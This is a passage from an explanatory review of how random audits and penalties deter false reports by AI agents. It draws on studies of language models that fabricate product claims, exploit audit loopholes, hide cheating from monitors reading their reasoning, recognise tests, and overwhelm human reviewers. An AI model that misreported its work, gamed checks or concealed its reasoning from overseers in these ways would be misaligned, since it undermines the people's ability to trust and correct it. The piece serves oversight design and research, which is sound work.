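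The results for single checks support the same conclusion. A report that fails a full check has at least one bad claim among its four, so a random check of one claim should fail at least a quarter as often. That would be about 6.5% of the time, or roughly 20 failures in 300 audits, but the reported rate is zero. Smaller audits cover fewer claims, as the paper notes, but that explains only a lower rate, not a rate of zero. The single checks caught almost nothing, and only 0.6% of approved trades were bad.

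The paper also suggests that a tempted trader might report cautiously to avoid failing an audit, but an honest trader would produce the same figures. The drop in failed audits from 20% to 17% under the heavier penalty doesn't mean much either, because the first and last rows differ by six points even though they appear to use the same settings.

To show deterrence, an experiment needs a condition in which the sender lies when nobody checks. According to the paper's discussion, deception was higher when V was 2, L was 1 and q was 0, but neither table includes that condition. In a better test, the risk manager would accept unaudited claims at face value, and the experimenters would count false claims about bad trades and vary q on both sides of the threshold. Repeating the test with other models would also help, in case GPT-4.1 is unusually honest in this role. The paper lists as limitations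 its reliance on one model and fixed prompts, and the lack of a comparison in which the trader argues its case in free text.

### Choosing from a list of reports

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* explicitly lets models misreport how much each factor in a question influenced their answer. As explained earlier, a model does best by staying silent if the verifier audits factors in proportion to their ratings, and by telling the truth if the ratings don't affect the chance of an audit.

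The experiment tested three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models. Each received instructions to maximise its expected reward, a question, a description of the audit rule and a numbered list of ready-made reports. One report was truthful, one rated everything 0, one exaggerated everything, and others were uniform or in between. In one version, the prompt showed each report's expected reward beside it, and the model had to choose the report with the highest. In the other, the model had to work out the best choice from the audit rule.

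When the models were shown the rewards, they switched almost completely between staying silent and reporting truthfully as the audit rule changed. When they had to work out the rewards themselves, they adapted much less and chose the truthful report much less often.

The first result mostly shows that a model can find the largest number in a list when asked to. It also shows that any honesty these models have does not stop them from choosing a misleading report under such an instruction. Because the models were asked to maximise a number, the result doesn't show whether they would pursue rewards unprompted.

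The second result has more than one possible explanation. The description of proportional audits nearly reveals the loophole by including the fact that the verifier will essentially never audit a factor rated 0. A model only has to draw the obvious conclusion to exploit this, but to choose the truthful report it also has to know what influenced its answer, and models are often wrong about that. In one of the paper's examples, a model answered that a text didn't give the sales of a Roald Dahl story. It attributed this answer to one of the text's ten paragraphs, although altering any of the ten changed the answer. Such a model may fail to choose the truthful report because it doesn't know which report is truthful.

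The models also played repeated games with a running score. In the longest, two of the strongest models played 20 rounds and hid more factors under proportional audits. The gap appeared early and then stayed about the same, which the paper takes as a sign that these models quickly learned the incentive. But the models saw a description of the audit rule in every round, so the description alone could explain the gap. The paper treats the repeated games as evidence only of the direction of the effect.

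A model that doesn't calculate is less likely to find loopholes, but it is also harder to deter. When the audit rate is just above the threshold, honesty is only slightly better than false reporting, and that difference may be too small to affect what such a model reports.

### Merchants and noisy complaints

GPT-4.1 may have been little inclined to lie as a trader, but models acting as merchants lied readily. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online marketplace with 30 competing merchants and products from real catalogues. Each merchant was a language model that saw some of a product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. An added attribute counted as fabricated if the product's full record didn't support it. The four models were Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

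Language-model agents under pressure to compete fabricated 63–80% of the attributes they added, despite an instruction to be honest. Yang, Wang and colleagues tried six wordings of the instruction, including a strict order, an ethical appeal and a checklist. Only a warning about damage to the merchant's reputation substantially reduced fabrication, and only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Even with that warning, the two models fabricated 48% and 43% of the attributes they added, respectively, when told to win at all costs.

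The platform can't check claims against the truth and sees only complaints. Some misled buyers don't complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Let r be a merchant's reputation, from 0 to 1, and D the share of buyers who complain. After each round, the platform reduces r by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where c here sets the overall severity, λ makes the penalty harsher for merchants with good reputations, and τ is the complaint rate the platform tolerates. A better reputation brings more sales.

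Buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so detection power falls as a seller's reputation rises. The λ term raises the penalty to compensate. In the simulation λ is about 3.6, so for a given level of complaints the penalty is up to 4.6 times as severe at the top rating as at the bottom.

The tolerance τ protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. With it, they kept all their sales, but they lost 11% of their sales under the same penalty without it and 9% under a flat penalty. However, a tolerance also allows some lying. If 5% of satisfied buyers and 30% of misled buyers complain, a seller who misleads a tenth of its buyers has a complaint rate of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. That is about the tolerance in the study, so the seller would not be punished.

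The language models were bad at finding this limit. When told to fabricate as much as the tolerance allowed, they fabricated 47–77% of the attributes they added and incurred the penalty.

To find out whether the penalty itself made merchants more honest, Yang, Wang and colleagues compared four groups.

| Group | Does lying reduce reputation? | Extra note in the merchant's instructions |
|---|---|---|
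| A | No | None |
| B | No | A general request to reflect |
| C | Yes | The same general request |
| D | Yes | A reminder to watch reputation and sales, and to reconsider what may have reduced them |

Merchants in group D received their note only after their reputation fell, and groups B and C received theirs in the same rounds. Fabrication rates were about the same in groups A, B and C. In group D, where the note stayed once it appeared, the rate was about 60 percentage points lower than in B for the two models that lied most, and 17 and 34 points lower for the other two. When the note disappeared each time a merchant's reputation recovered, merchants went back to fabricating.

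The penalty had almost no effect on its own, even though merchants could see their star ratings. Yang, Wang and colleagues interpret the result in group D as self-interested honesty, because merchants who could lie without penalty kept lying. But those merchants never received the note that group D received. The researchers also mention that a version of the note shown in every round made merchants honest even when lying carried no penalty. The penalty may therefore have mattered mainly because it triggered the note. A group that received group D's note at the same times, but without any penalty, would help separate the two effects.

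Explaining the penalty in advance changed the merchants' written reasoning more than their behaviour. Penalised merchants were told in every round that fabrication reduces reputation and therefore sales. They wrote about correcting themselves in 27–69% of their explanations, but their fabrication rate stayed near 50%. With the note used in group D, that share rose to 62–80% and fabrication fell to 6–31%.

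Buyers gained some protection even from merchants who kept lying, because a poor reputation reduced those merchants' sales.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

The risk manager, the verifier and the platform all apply fixed rules, so they can't choose to audit less, as a human inspector might. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) uses a repeated inspection game with a more responsive opponent, an algorithm that takes account of how often the participant has shirked. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained both a *solver* that answers programming problems and an *auditor* that looks for mistakes in the answers.

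In their basic model, the auditor pays c for each audit, earns R for catching a wrong answer and pays a fine e for flagging a correct one. The solver gains V from giving a wrong but plausible answer, which it keeps even if caught, and loses L if an audit exposes it. In the mixed equilibrium, the share of wrong answers x and the audit rate q are

x = (c + e)/(R + e) and q = V/L.

With c = 1, R = 10 and no fine for false alarms, 10% of answers are wrong, as with the hired auditor discussed earlier. A fine of 1 for false alarms raises this to 18%, because more answers must be wrong for auditing to be worthwhile. As in the inspection game, penalising the solver more heavily lowers the audit rate but doesn't change the share of wrong answers.

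With fixed rewards, training may also never settle at this equilibrium. If the solver becomes more reliable, the auditor learns to audit less, and the solver then has less reason to stay reliable. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small programming model, served as both solver and auditor. The solver either wrote a program or abstained. The auditor read the program and either wrote one test that a faulty program should fail or abstained. The benchmark's own tests then determined whether the program was correct. Training alternated between solver and auditor for 80 rounds, and after each round a controller used recent results to choose one of eight reward tables for the next. The comparison runs either kept one table throughout or trained the solver alone with the same total number of training steps.

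| Training | Wrong answers as a share of all attempts and abstentions |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards for right or wrong only | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

Under the fixed default rewards, the auditor abstained 99.7% of the time when Agarwal and colleagues tested it partway through training. They attribute this to the conflict in their model, in which a more reliable solver leaves the auditor with too little reason to inspect. But about 60% of the solver's answers to held-out problems were still wrong at the end of training, so the auditor had many errors to catch unless the solver found the training problems much easier. The default rewards suggest another reason. The auditor never lost points for abstaining, but it could lose 1 point for a test that wrongly failed a correct program, and it lost 2 for an invalid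 test. An auditor that often wrote bad tests would learn to abstain however many errors the solver made.

The fall from 61.9% to 28.6% is large, but it comes from a single training run, as does each comparison. It also isn't clear that choosing the rewards well caused the fall. The controller used each of the eight tables between 8 and 11 times, and by the end it rated them nearly equally. Switching between the tables at random might have worked as well, but this wasn't tested. Two of the tables also gave larger rewards for abstaining than the default did.

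Much of the improvement came from abstaining more often. To see whether the solver abstained on the right problems, Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer everything. Its answers then failed on 86% of the held-out problems it would have skipped, compared with 58% of all problems, so it had learned something about when it was likely to fail. This is useful in an agent that reports its own work, since the developer in our running example wants the agent to admit failure.

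Simply rewarding abstention doesn't have the same effect. When the researchers trained a solver alone and gave it 0.1 points for abstaining, it abstained on 97.5% of problems and solved 1.5%.

The improvement carried over only partly to LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems. The solver answered wrongly in 56.8% of its responses, compared with 84.0% after training with fixed right-or-wrong rewards, but it also solved fewer problems. It scored lower than the untrained model on Agarwal and colleagues' measure of value, which gives a correct answer 1 point, an abstention 0.1 and an undetected wrong answer −1. When forced to answer every problem, it failed on 85%, about the same as the untrained model, so it had learned when to abstain on these problems but had not become better at solving them.

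Most of the benefit came from the trained solver. On the original held-out problems, the untrained pair scored −0.05 on the same scale, and the fully trained pair scored 0.21. The trained solver with the untrained auditor scored 0.18, while the untrained solver with the trained auditor scored 0.09. The trained solver therefore kept most of its improvement without the auditor it had trained with.

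### Reasoning about penalties and being shaped by them

The solver's instructions mention neither rewards nor an auditor, so the solver had no stated penalty to reason about. The penalties must therefore have worked by changing the model during training. Agarwal and colleagues call a behaviour "incentivized" when training makes it more likely, whether or not the model thinks about rewards.

Gains can shape a model in the same way. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models with a reward model, a program that scores responses in place of a human. Before this training, the small models invented details in 83–95% of answers about nonexistent things such as studies, laws and towns. The rate rose to 97–100% with a reward model that favoured confident detail over an honest admission of uncertainty, and fell to 17–30% with one that tended to favour deflecting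 the question.

The deterrence threshold applies to both kinds of sender, since training, on average, makes lying more common if lies earn more reward than honest reports. But the consequences for auditing differ:

- A secret audit can't deter a model that reasons about penalties, but in training it works as well as an announced one.
- A reasoning model can respond at once to a new penalty described in its instructions. A model that has only been shaped by penalties keeps its old habits until someone trains it again.
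- A reasoning model can take account of a penalty it has never received. Training can discourage a lie only if the model tells such lies during training and audits catch some of them.

This last difference weakens Becker's case for rare, heavy penalties. In the developer's example, a lie has the same expected payoff under 20 audits a month with a penalty of 115 points as under two or three audits a month with a penalty of 990. Suppose the coding agent tells 100 lies during training. If no audit catches any of them, training will have rewarded every lie. The chance of this is about one in 4,000 under the first scheme and 37% under the second.

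Wang and colleagues tested this trade-off by auditing a random share of a 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses during training. Two larger and more accurate reward models scored each audited response in place of the usual one, and the response also received a fine if the usual score had been much too high. They varied the audit rate and the fine while keeping their product at 1. Two other language models then judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model.

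| Chance of audit | Size of fine | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | No fine | 68.0% |
| 5% | 20 | About 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent audits with small fines did better than rare audits with large ones. Raising the audit rate tenfold increased the share of wins by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Wang and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the fact that rare, large fines make training erratic, because a few fined responses dominate each update. The rare fines cut the share of the model's apparent improvement that the more accurate scores didn't support from 41% to 20%, but they hardly improved its answers.

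More frequent audits also give the model more accurate scores to learn from, which could improve its results even without deterrence. At a 5% audit rate, accurate scores without fines raised the share of wins by 1.4 percentage points, a third of the increase with fines, so Wang and colleagues conclude that deterrence explains most of the effect. However, they ran this comparison only at 5%. If the benefit of accurate scores grew in proportion to the audit rate, it would be 5.6 points at 20%, more than the total increase at that rate. The experiment also penalises inflated scores rather than knowingly false reports, so it is only indirect evidence about misreporting.

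A model shaped by training may also find loopholes that it couldn't work out by reasoning. Wang and colleagues tried auditing only the responses on which two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed amount. They then looked for an excess of responses with disagreement just below this limit, as economists look for incomes just below a tax threshold. There were 3.7% more of these than a smooth distribution would predict, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The difference could still be due to chance (95% interval −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points), and the share of responses audited rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%, so the model did not escape audits overall. But if the effect is real, a very small model had begun to learn where the audit limit was without being told the rule, whereas the much larger models acting as merchants overshot a limit they had been told to aim for.

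## Designing audits for automated agents

A penalty for a false report deters an automated sender only if it affects whatever determines the next report, which could be the agent's memory, its training or a company's decisions. A taxpayer who pays a fine remembers it the following year, but a coding agent may start each task with no record of the last one, and the supplier probably bears any financial loss from the agent's false report.

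### What can serve as a penalty

| Penalty | Who bears it | What it needs in order to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Lost payment | The company that supplies the agent | The company can change how the agent behaves |
| Lost access, such as permission to work unsupervised | The agent and the people who rely on it | The agent sees its audit record when it reports |
| Negative reward in training | The model | Audits catch this kind of lie during training |

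Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that an incentive must depend on verified results rather than the agent's own claims, and must change what the agent can do or receive. By this definition, motivational text in a prompt is not an incentive. In 240 runs of two language models on 60 tasks, such text had no detectable effect on success. A policy that gave the agents more resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. However, extra computing power would also help an agent that was indifferent to rewards, so this result doesn't show that the agents responded to incentives.

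Losing access works as a penalty only if the agent has some continuity between tasks. Suppose permission to work unsupervised is worth 0.4 points per task to the coding agent. Losing it for 100 tasks would then amount to the 40-point penalty in the developer's case. If the agent keeps no record between tasks, the loss falls on later runs that had no part in the decision to lie, and the effective penalty is zero. The developer could link the penalty to the lie again by showing the agent its audit record at the start of each task. That may not be enough, since the language-model merchants described earlier could see their star ratings and mostly kept lying until a note told them to reconsider.

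Some models may make the connection to training unprompted. In *Misaligned!*, thezvi quotes the testing organisation Apollo Research, which found that GLM-5.3 reasoned in only one or two of every thousand runs that a bad action during training could become a habit. This is only partly good news, because a model that reasons this way could also behave well in training just to avoid being changed.

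### Copies that share a policy

Copies of a model usually share a *policy*, the rule that determines what the model does in each situation. Suppose 300 copies each send one false report, and each report has an independent 1% chance of detection. The chance that the receiver catches at least one is

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> = 95%.

How strongly this deters lying depends on what the receiver does after it catches a copy. If it punishes only that copy, each copy still faces a 1% risk of punishment. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, a lie then has an expected payoff of 0.95.

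At a 1% chance of detection, the penalty for a lie has to be 99 times the gain from it. One copy of a model rarely has that much to lose, but a company that rents out thousands of copies might. Suppose the copies make 300 reports one after another, and the receiver stops using the model as soon as it catches a lie. A policy of always lying would produce about 94 undetected lies on average before the first catch or the end of the reports. The lost business deters lying only if it outweighs the gains from those lies and the company responds by changing the policy. Retraining the model after a catch could also change every copy at once.

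The 95% also assumes that each copy is detected independently of the others, which is doubtful when the copies all lie in the same way. If the auditor can always detect 1% of the possible methods of lying and never detects the rest, 300 copies that all use the same randomly chosen method have a 99% chance of escaping detection entirely.

Auditors can share blind spots with senders too. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by a related model, GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the other model's full written reasoning. OpenAI's published account doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records. The reasoning may have included excuses that the auditor accepted.

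### Recognising a check

An agent that can tell a test from real work can behave well in the test and lie elsewhere. According to Exame, OpenAI measured how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions OpenAI analysed from its coding agent, Codex. The models could therefore partly tell tests from real work. They also sometimes suspected a test during real work, which might keep a wary agent honest there.

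The receiver can avoid this problem by auditing real reports and choosing which ones only after the agent has sent them. The agent then cannot tell from the task whether its report will be audited.

However, the agent may know which lies an audit would expose. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that training favours models that follow the rules only where a trainer would notice a violation. Such a model avoids the penalties and also collects the rewards for unnoticed violations, which a model that always follows the rules gives up.

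An average value of d can therefore be misleading. Suppose audits always expose lies about test results but never lies about which files the agent read. If the two kinds of lie are equally common, d averages 0.5. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, an audit rate of 40% then seems enough to deter lying. But an agent that lies only about files will never be caught, whatever the audit rate. The developer should measure d separately for each kind of claim and add a different check wherever d is low.

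### Sharing 40 audits among 1,000 reports

Suppose a receiver gets 1,000 reports and can audit 40. An audit exposes a lie 80% of the time and never produces a false accusation, and the penalty for being caught is 4. In 50 of the reports, which might cover software releases, a successful lie would gain the sender 4. In the other 950, which might cover formatting changes, it would gain only 0.02.

| Reports | Gain from a lie | Audit rate needed | Audits needed | Payoff of a lie if the receiver audits 4% of all reports |
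|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 62.5% | 31.3 | 3.74 |
| 950 | 0.02 | 0.62% | 5.9 | −0.11 |

The targeted rates need about 37 audits, so the budget of 40 is enough. A uniform rate of 4% uses all 40, but it deters the small lies far more than necessary and leaves the 50 valuable ones almost as profitable as with no audits. A uniform rate high enough to deter the valuable lies would take 625 audits.

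The receiver should classify reports by the task it assigned, because if senders chose the category, they would describe a software release as a formatting change. The six audits of low-value reports also provide the report-independent floor discussed earlier.

The three audits left in reserve would cover four extra high-value reports, but a fifth would take the total just over 40. As in the benefits example, a shortage can make lying profitable for everyone, so an uncertain receiver should keep more in reserve.

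Extra audits help only if the auditor can still do them carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that human reviewers tire, so sending them too many of an agent's actions for approval can reduce safety. If a reviewer exposes 80% of lies when doing 40 audits but only 50% when rushing through 60, the 60 audits deter slightly less, since 60 × 0.5 = 30 and 40 × 0.8 = 32. An agent could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with actions that need approval.

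For some reports, no available penalty can match the harm. A false report that a backup is complete could lead to the loss of a whole database, and no deduction of points would make up for that. The receiver should check every report of this kind before acting on it, ideally by two different methods. If each method misses 20% of false reports and their errors are independent, the two together will miss only 4%.

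### Measuring detection power with planted errors

In this example, 40 audits are enough only if d is at least 0.743. The receiver can estimate d by planting known false reports among the real ones, without telling the auditor which they are, and counting how many of the planted reports the auditor exposes.

A reliable estimate takes many planted reports. If the auditor exposes 16 of 20, the estimate is 80% with a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below the required 74.3%. With 160 of 200 exposed, the standard error falls to 2.8 points, which puts 74.3% about two standard errors below the estimate. Those 200 checks would use up five periods' budget for a human auditor. An automatic auditor can do them cheaply, but a new version would need testing again.

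Planted errors can also be used to test ways of choosing which actions to check. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) uses an outside model to estimate how likely each of an agent's tool calls is to be right. The researchers planted an error in each run and then checked one call. Checking the call with the lowest estimated confidence led to a repair in 92% of runs on one set of tasks and 65% on another, compared with 42% and 40% when they chose the call at random.

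These planted errors may look less plausible than real lies because no sender was trying to hide them, so tests like this probably overestimate d for deliberate misreports. The developer could get a more realistic estimate by asking another model to write false reports meant to convince the auditor.

### Auditing the least confident reports

If auditors skip the outside model and check the reports that agents say they are least confident in, they can cover fewer false reports than they would by choosing at random. Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, notes evidence that on hard tasks a model's stated confidence is inversely related to its accuracy. Suppose that 15 of 50 confident reports are false but only 5 of 50 hesitant ones are. Twenty audits of hesitant reports would cover two false reports on average, while 20 audits drawn at random from all 100 would cover four.

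That problem arises even with honest agents. An agent that wants to avoid an audit can also state high confidence, as the agents did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

An agent's stated confidence can still be useful if the receiver checks some reports at every confidence level. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimates GPT-5.5's accuracy on a set of exam questions by grouping its answers by confidence and having people check some from each group. With 200 checks, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when each group received the same number of checks, and 2.46 points when larger groups received proportionally more. Most answers fell into a few confidence levels, so equal allocation used too many checks on the rare ones. The method doesn't deter lying by itself, but it measures how often a model is right, which a receiver needs to know to estimate how many false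 reports to expect.

### Auditing companies that sell AI services

The earlier theory applies more directly when the sender is a company selling access to a model, because the company can calculate expected penalties. The company might secretly serve a cheaper model, run the advertised one at lower numerical precision, or bill for too many *tokens*, the pieces of text that models process and companies charge for.

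*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes random audits for all three. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which fixes the model without revealing it. For each answer, it also commits to the scores the model gave to possible next tokens. An auditor sends queries that look like those of ordinary users and asks for a proof only after receiving the answers. The proof shows how far the committed scores were from those the advertised model would have produced with exact arithmetic. Rounding errors produce small, predictable differences, while a substituted model produces larger ones.

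The number of audits needed doesn't depend on how many queries the company handles. In Guo and colleagues' example, the company cheats on 10% of queries, and an audit detects a dishonest answer only 1% of the time. Each audited query therefore has a 0.1% chance of exposing the company, and the number needed for a 95% chance overall is

log(0.05)/log(0.999) ≈ 3,000.

The proofs slow the service by less than 1%. Guo and colleagues assume that the company cannot tell the auditor from its customers. If the company recognised half of the auditor's queries and answered those honestly, the chance of catching it would fall from 95% to 78%.

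If the company cheats on only 1% of queries, the same audits have just a 26% chance of exposing it. But it also gains less, so small-scale cheating is easier to deter. Suppose cheating on every query would earn the company 100, and it keeps its gains even if caught. A penalty of about 4 would deter cheating on 1% of queries, and about 10.5 would deter cheating on 10%. Deterring cheating on every query takes a penalty of 100, even though exposure is then almost certain. The contract therefore has to base the penalty on the largest fraud the company could commit.

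### Testing a bill one answer at a time

Token bills are hard to check because a model can produce the same text from different tokens. For example, "Morocco" might be one token or three. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) give an auditor access to the model's next-token probabilities. For every answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that text and subtracts this from the number billed to get a difference, E.

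The auditor starts a running score at 1 and multiplies it after each answer by 1 + λE, where λ controls how much each answer can change the score. If the company bills honestly, E averages zero, so the score doesn't grow on average. A non-negative score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor accuses the company only if the score passes 20. With λ = 0.05, if the company overcharged by exactly one token per answer, the score would pass 20 after 62 answers.

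In experiments with several models and ways of overcharging, the test exposed dishonest billing within about 70 answers and kept false accusations below 5%. The auditor can check the score after every answer and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Checking repeatedly would raise the false-alarm rate of an ordinary test designed for a fixed number of answers.

### Lost payment as a penalty

A customer who can't inspect the company's computers can still tie payment to the quality of the answers. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) study customers who run a cheap check first and then decide whether to pay for a better one. If the customer can decide at random whether to run the second check and can promise unlimited payments, there is no best contract, because the customer can always save a little more by running that check less often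 and promising a larger payment when it is run. Border and Sobel's example with very large refunds works in much the same way. A best contract does exist if payments after the second check can't exceed payments without it, or if the customer can't commit to how often the second check is run.

A company's expected loss also changes when customers can leave. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, show that paying only if every answer is good fails when customers leave after the first bad one. Those customers never pay, so the company has no reason to use its better model for them. Payment per success can also fail. In data on two Claude models, the better one succeeded in 61% of tasks and cost 27.03 per attempt, while the cheaper one succeeded in 50% and cost 8.05. A customer who leaves after one success pays the same either way, but producing that success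 costs the company about 44 on average with the better model and 16 with the cheaper one. Velasevic and colleagues find that the cheapest contract that works no matter when the customer leaves bases payment on a running statistical test of which model is producing the answers.

### Security games

In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using *Stackelberg security games* to divide up oversight. In these games, a defender with limited resources commits to a random pattern of protection, and an attacker observes the pattern and then picks a target. Los Angeles International Airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service have used these games to plan patrols.

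Suppose one reviewer can cover either medical or coding uses of a model, but only one at a time. An attacker gains 6 from an unreviewed attack in medicine, 2 from one in coding, and nothing from an attack that the reviewer covers. If the reviewer divides their time evenly, the attacker chooses medicine and gains 3 on average. If the reviewer spends three quarters of their time on medicine, the attacker gains an average of only 1.5 from either target. If the reviewer never covered coding, the attacker would switch to it and gain 2.

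Kim and colleagues treat the strategic attacker as a person or institution rather than the AI model. An attacker might be a paid annotator who corrupts the feedback used to train a model, where altering 1% to 5% of the data can be enough to change the model's behaviour. The defender would recheck the most influential data more often, but choose partly at random so that annotators couldn't predict what would be checked. Kim and colleagues also suggest using the method to assign reviewers to subject areas and models to tasks.

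The main difficulty is estimating the payoffs. An airport can list its terminals and estimate the damage from an attack on each, but a company testing a new model doesn't have a complete list of ways the model could fail, and one failure may involve several tasks. A mistaken estimate of the harm could lead reviewers to check the wrong tasks, so the case for a minimum audit rate applies here too.

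### When a penalty teaches concealment

Penalizing lies during training can teach an agent to hide them instead of telling the truth. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn rewards for completing tasks and lose points when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violations still raise the average reward after penalties, training teaches the agent to treat safety rules as obstacles, and more training can make it better at evading the monitor. In the terms used here, training lowers d, so an audit rate that was above the threshold at the start may no longer be high enough.

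*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes a similar failure with rewards. When the reward depended on an agent's own reports about repairs, the reported score rose almost to its maximum while the agent did less real repair work. In another task, where the reward depended on verified output, the agent did more real work but also broke more rules about which resources it could use. Verifying results therefore fixed the false reports but did not make the agent follow other rules.

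Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes one of the company's training runs in which training acted directly on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but solutions with the characteristics of cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

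The training pressure therefore reduced disclosure without reducing cheating. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning cheating at about the same rate. This supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in disclosure. It was a small run, and Google did not use it for any released model.

If an auditor could detect cheating only by reading about it in the reasoning, d would have fallen from at most 89% to at most 64%. With a penalty of 4, the largest gain that auditing every report could deter would have fallen from about 32 to 7. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying that it avoids using its monitors' findings as a training signal. A receiver can follow the same principle by penalising reports that it has independently verified to be false, and by never penalising an agent for admitting a fault.

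### Agents that may not weigh penalties

Random audits may not deter agents that don't weigh expected penalties. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents had to balance honesty, confidentiality and completing a task. Some recognised in their reasoning that a statement was false, then persuaded themselves that it was "not a lie". An agent that reasons this way may not connect its statement with a penalty for lying, however large.

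Unclear instructions may explain other cases. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding agents faced a test that contradicted the specification they had to follow. Five of seven models cheated. The researchers then repeated some of the episodes, in which the cheating rate had been 88%, with one added sentence stating whether the test or the specification took priority. No model cheated in the 280 repeated episodes, even though the researchers had not raised the penalty or the chance of an audit, and the agent reported the conflict in 279 of them.

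Clear instructions are cheaper than audits, so a developer should try them first. But they resolve only conflicts the developer has foreseen, and instructions to be honest barely helped with the merchants. Penalties in training can still affect how an agent behaves even if it never thinks about them, and the company behind an agent may weigh its own losses even if the agent doesn't.

Audits are also useful for catching false reports when nothing deters the sender. If a fraction x of reports is false whatever the receiver does, an audit is worthwhile when xdH exceeds c, so the receiver should audit the reports with the greatest expected harm rather than those with the greatest gain to the sender. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security company Gray Swan found cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable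 5.2 in scenarios that gave them the opportunity. If reports were false at those rates, a 15-minute audit with a detection power of 0.8 would be worthwhile when the developer would lose more than about 39 hours of work to a false report at the lower rate, or 8 hours at the higher one.
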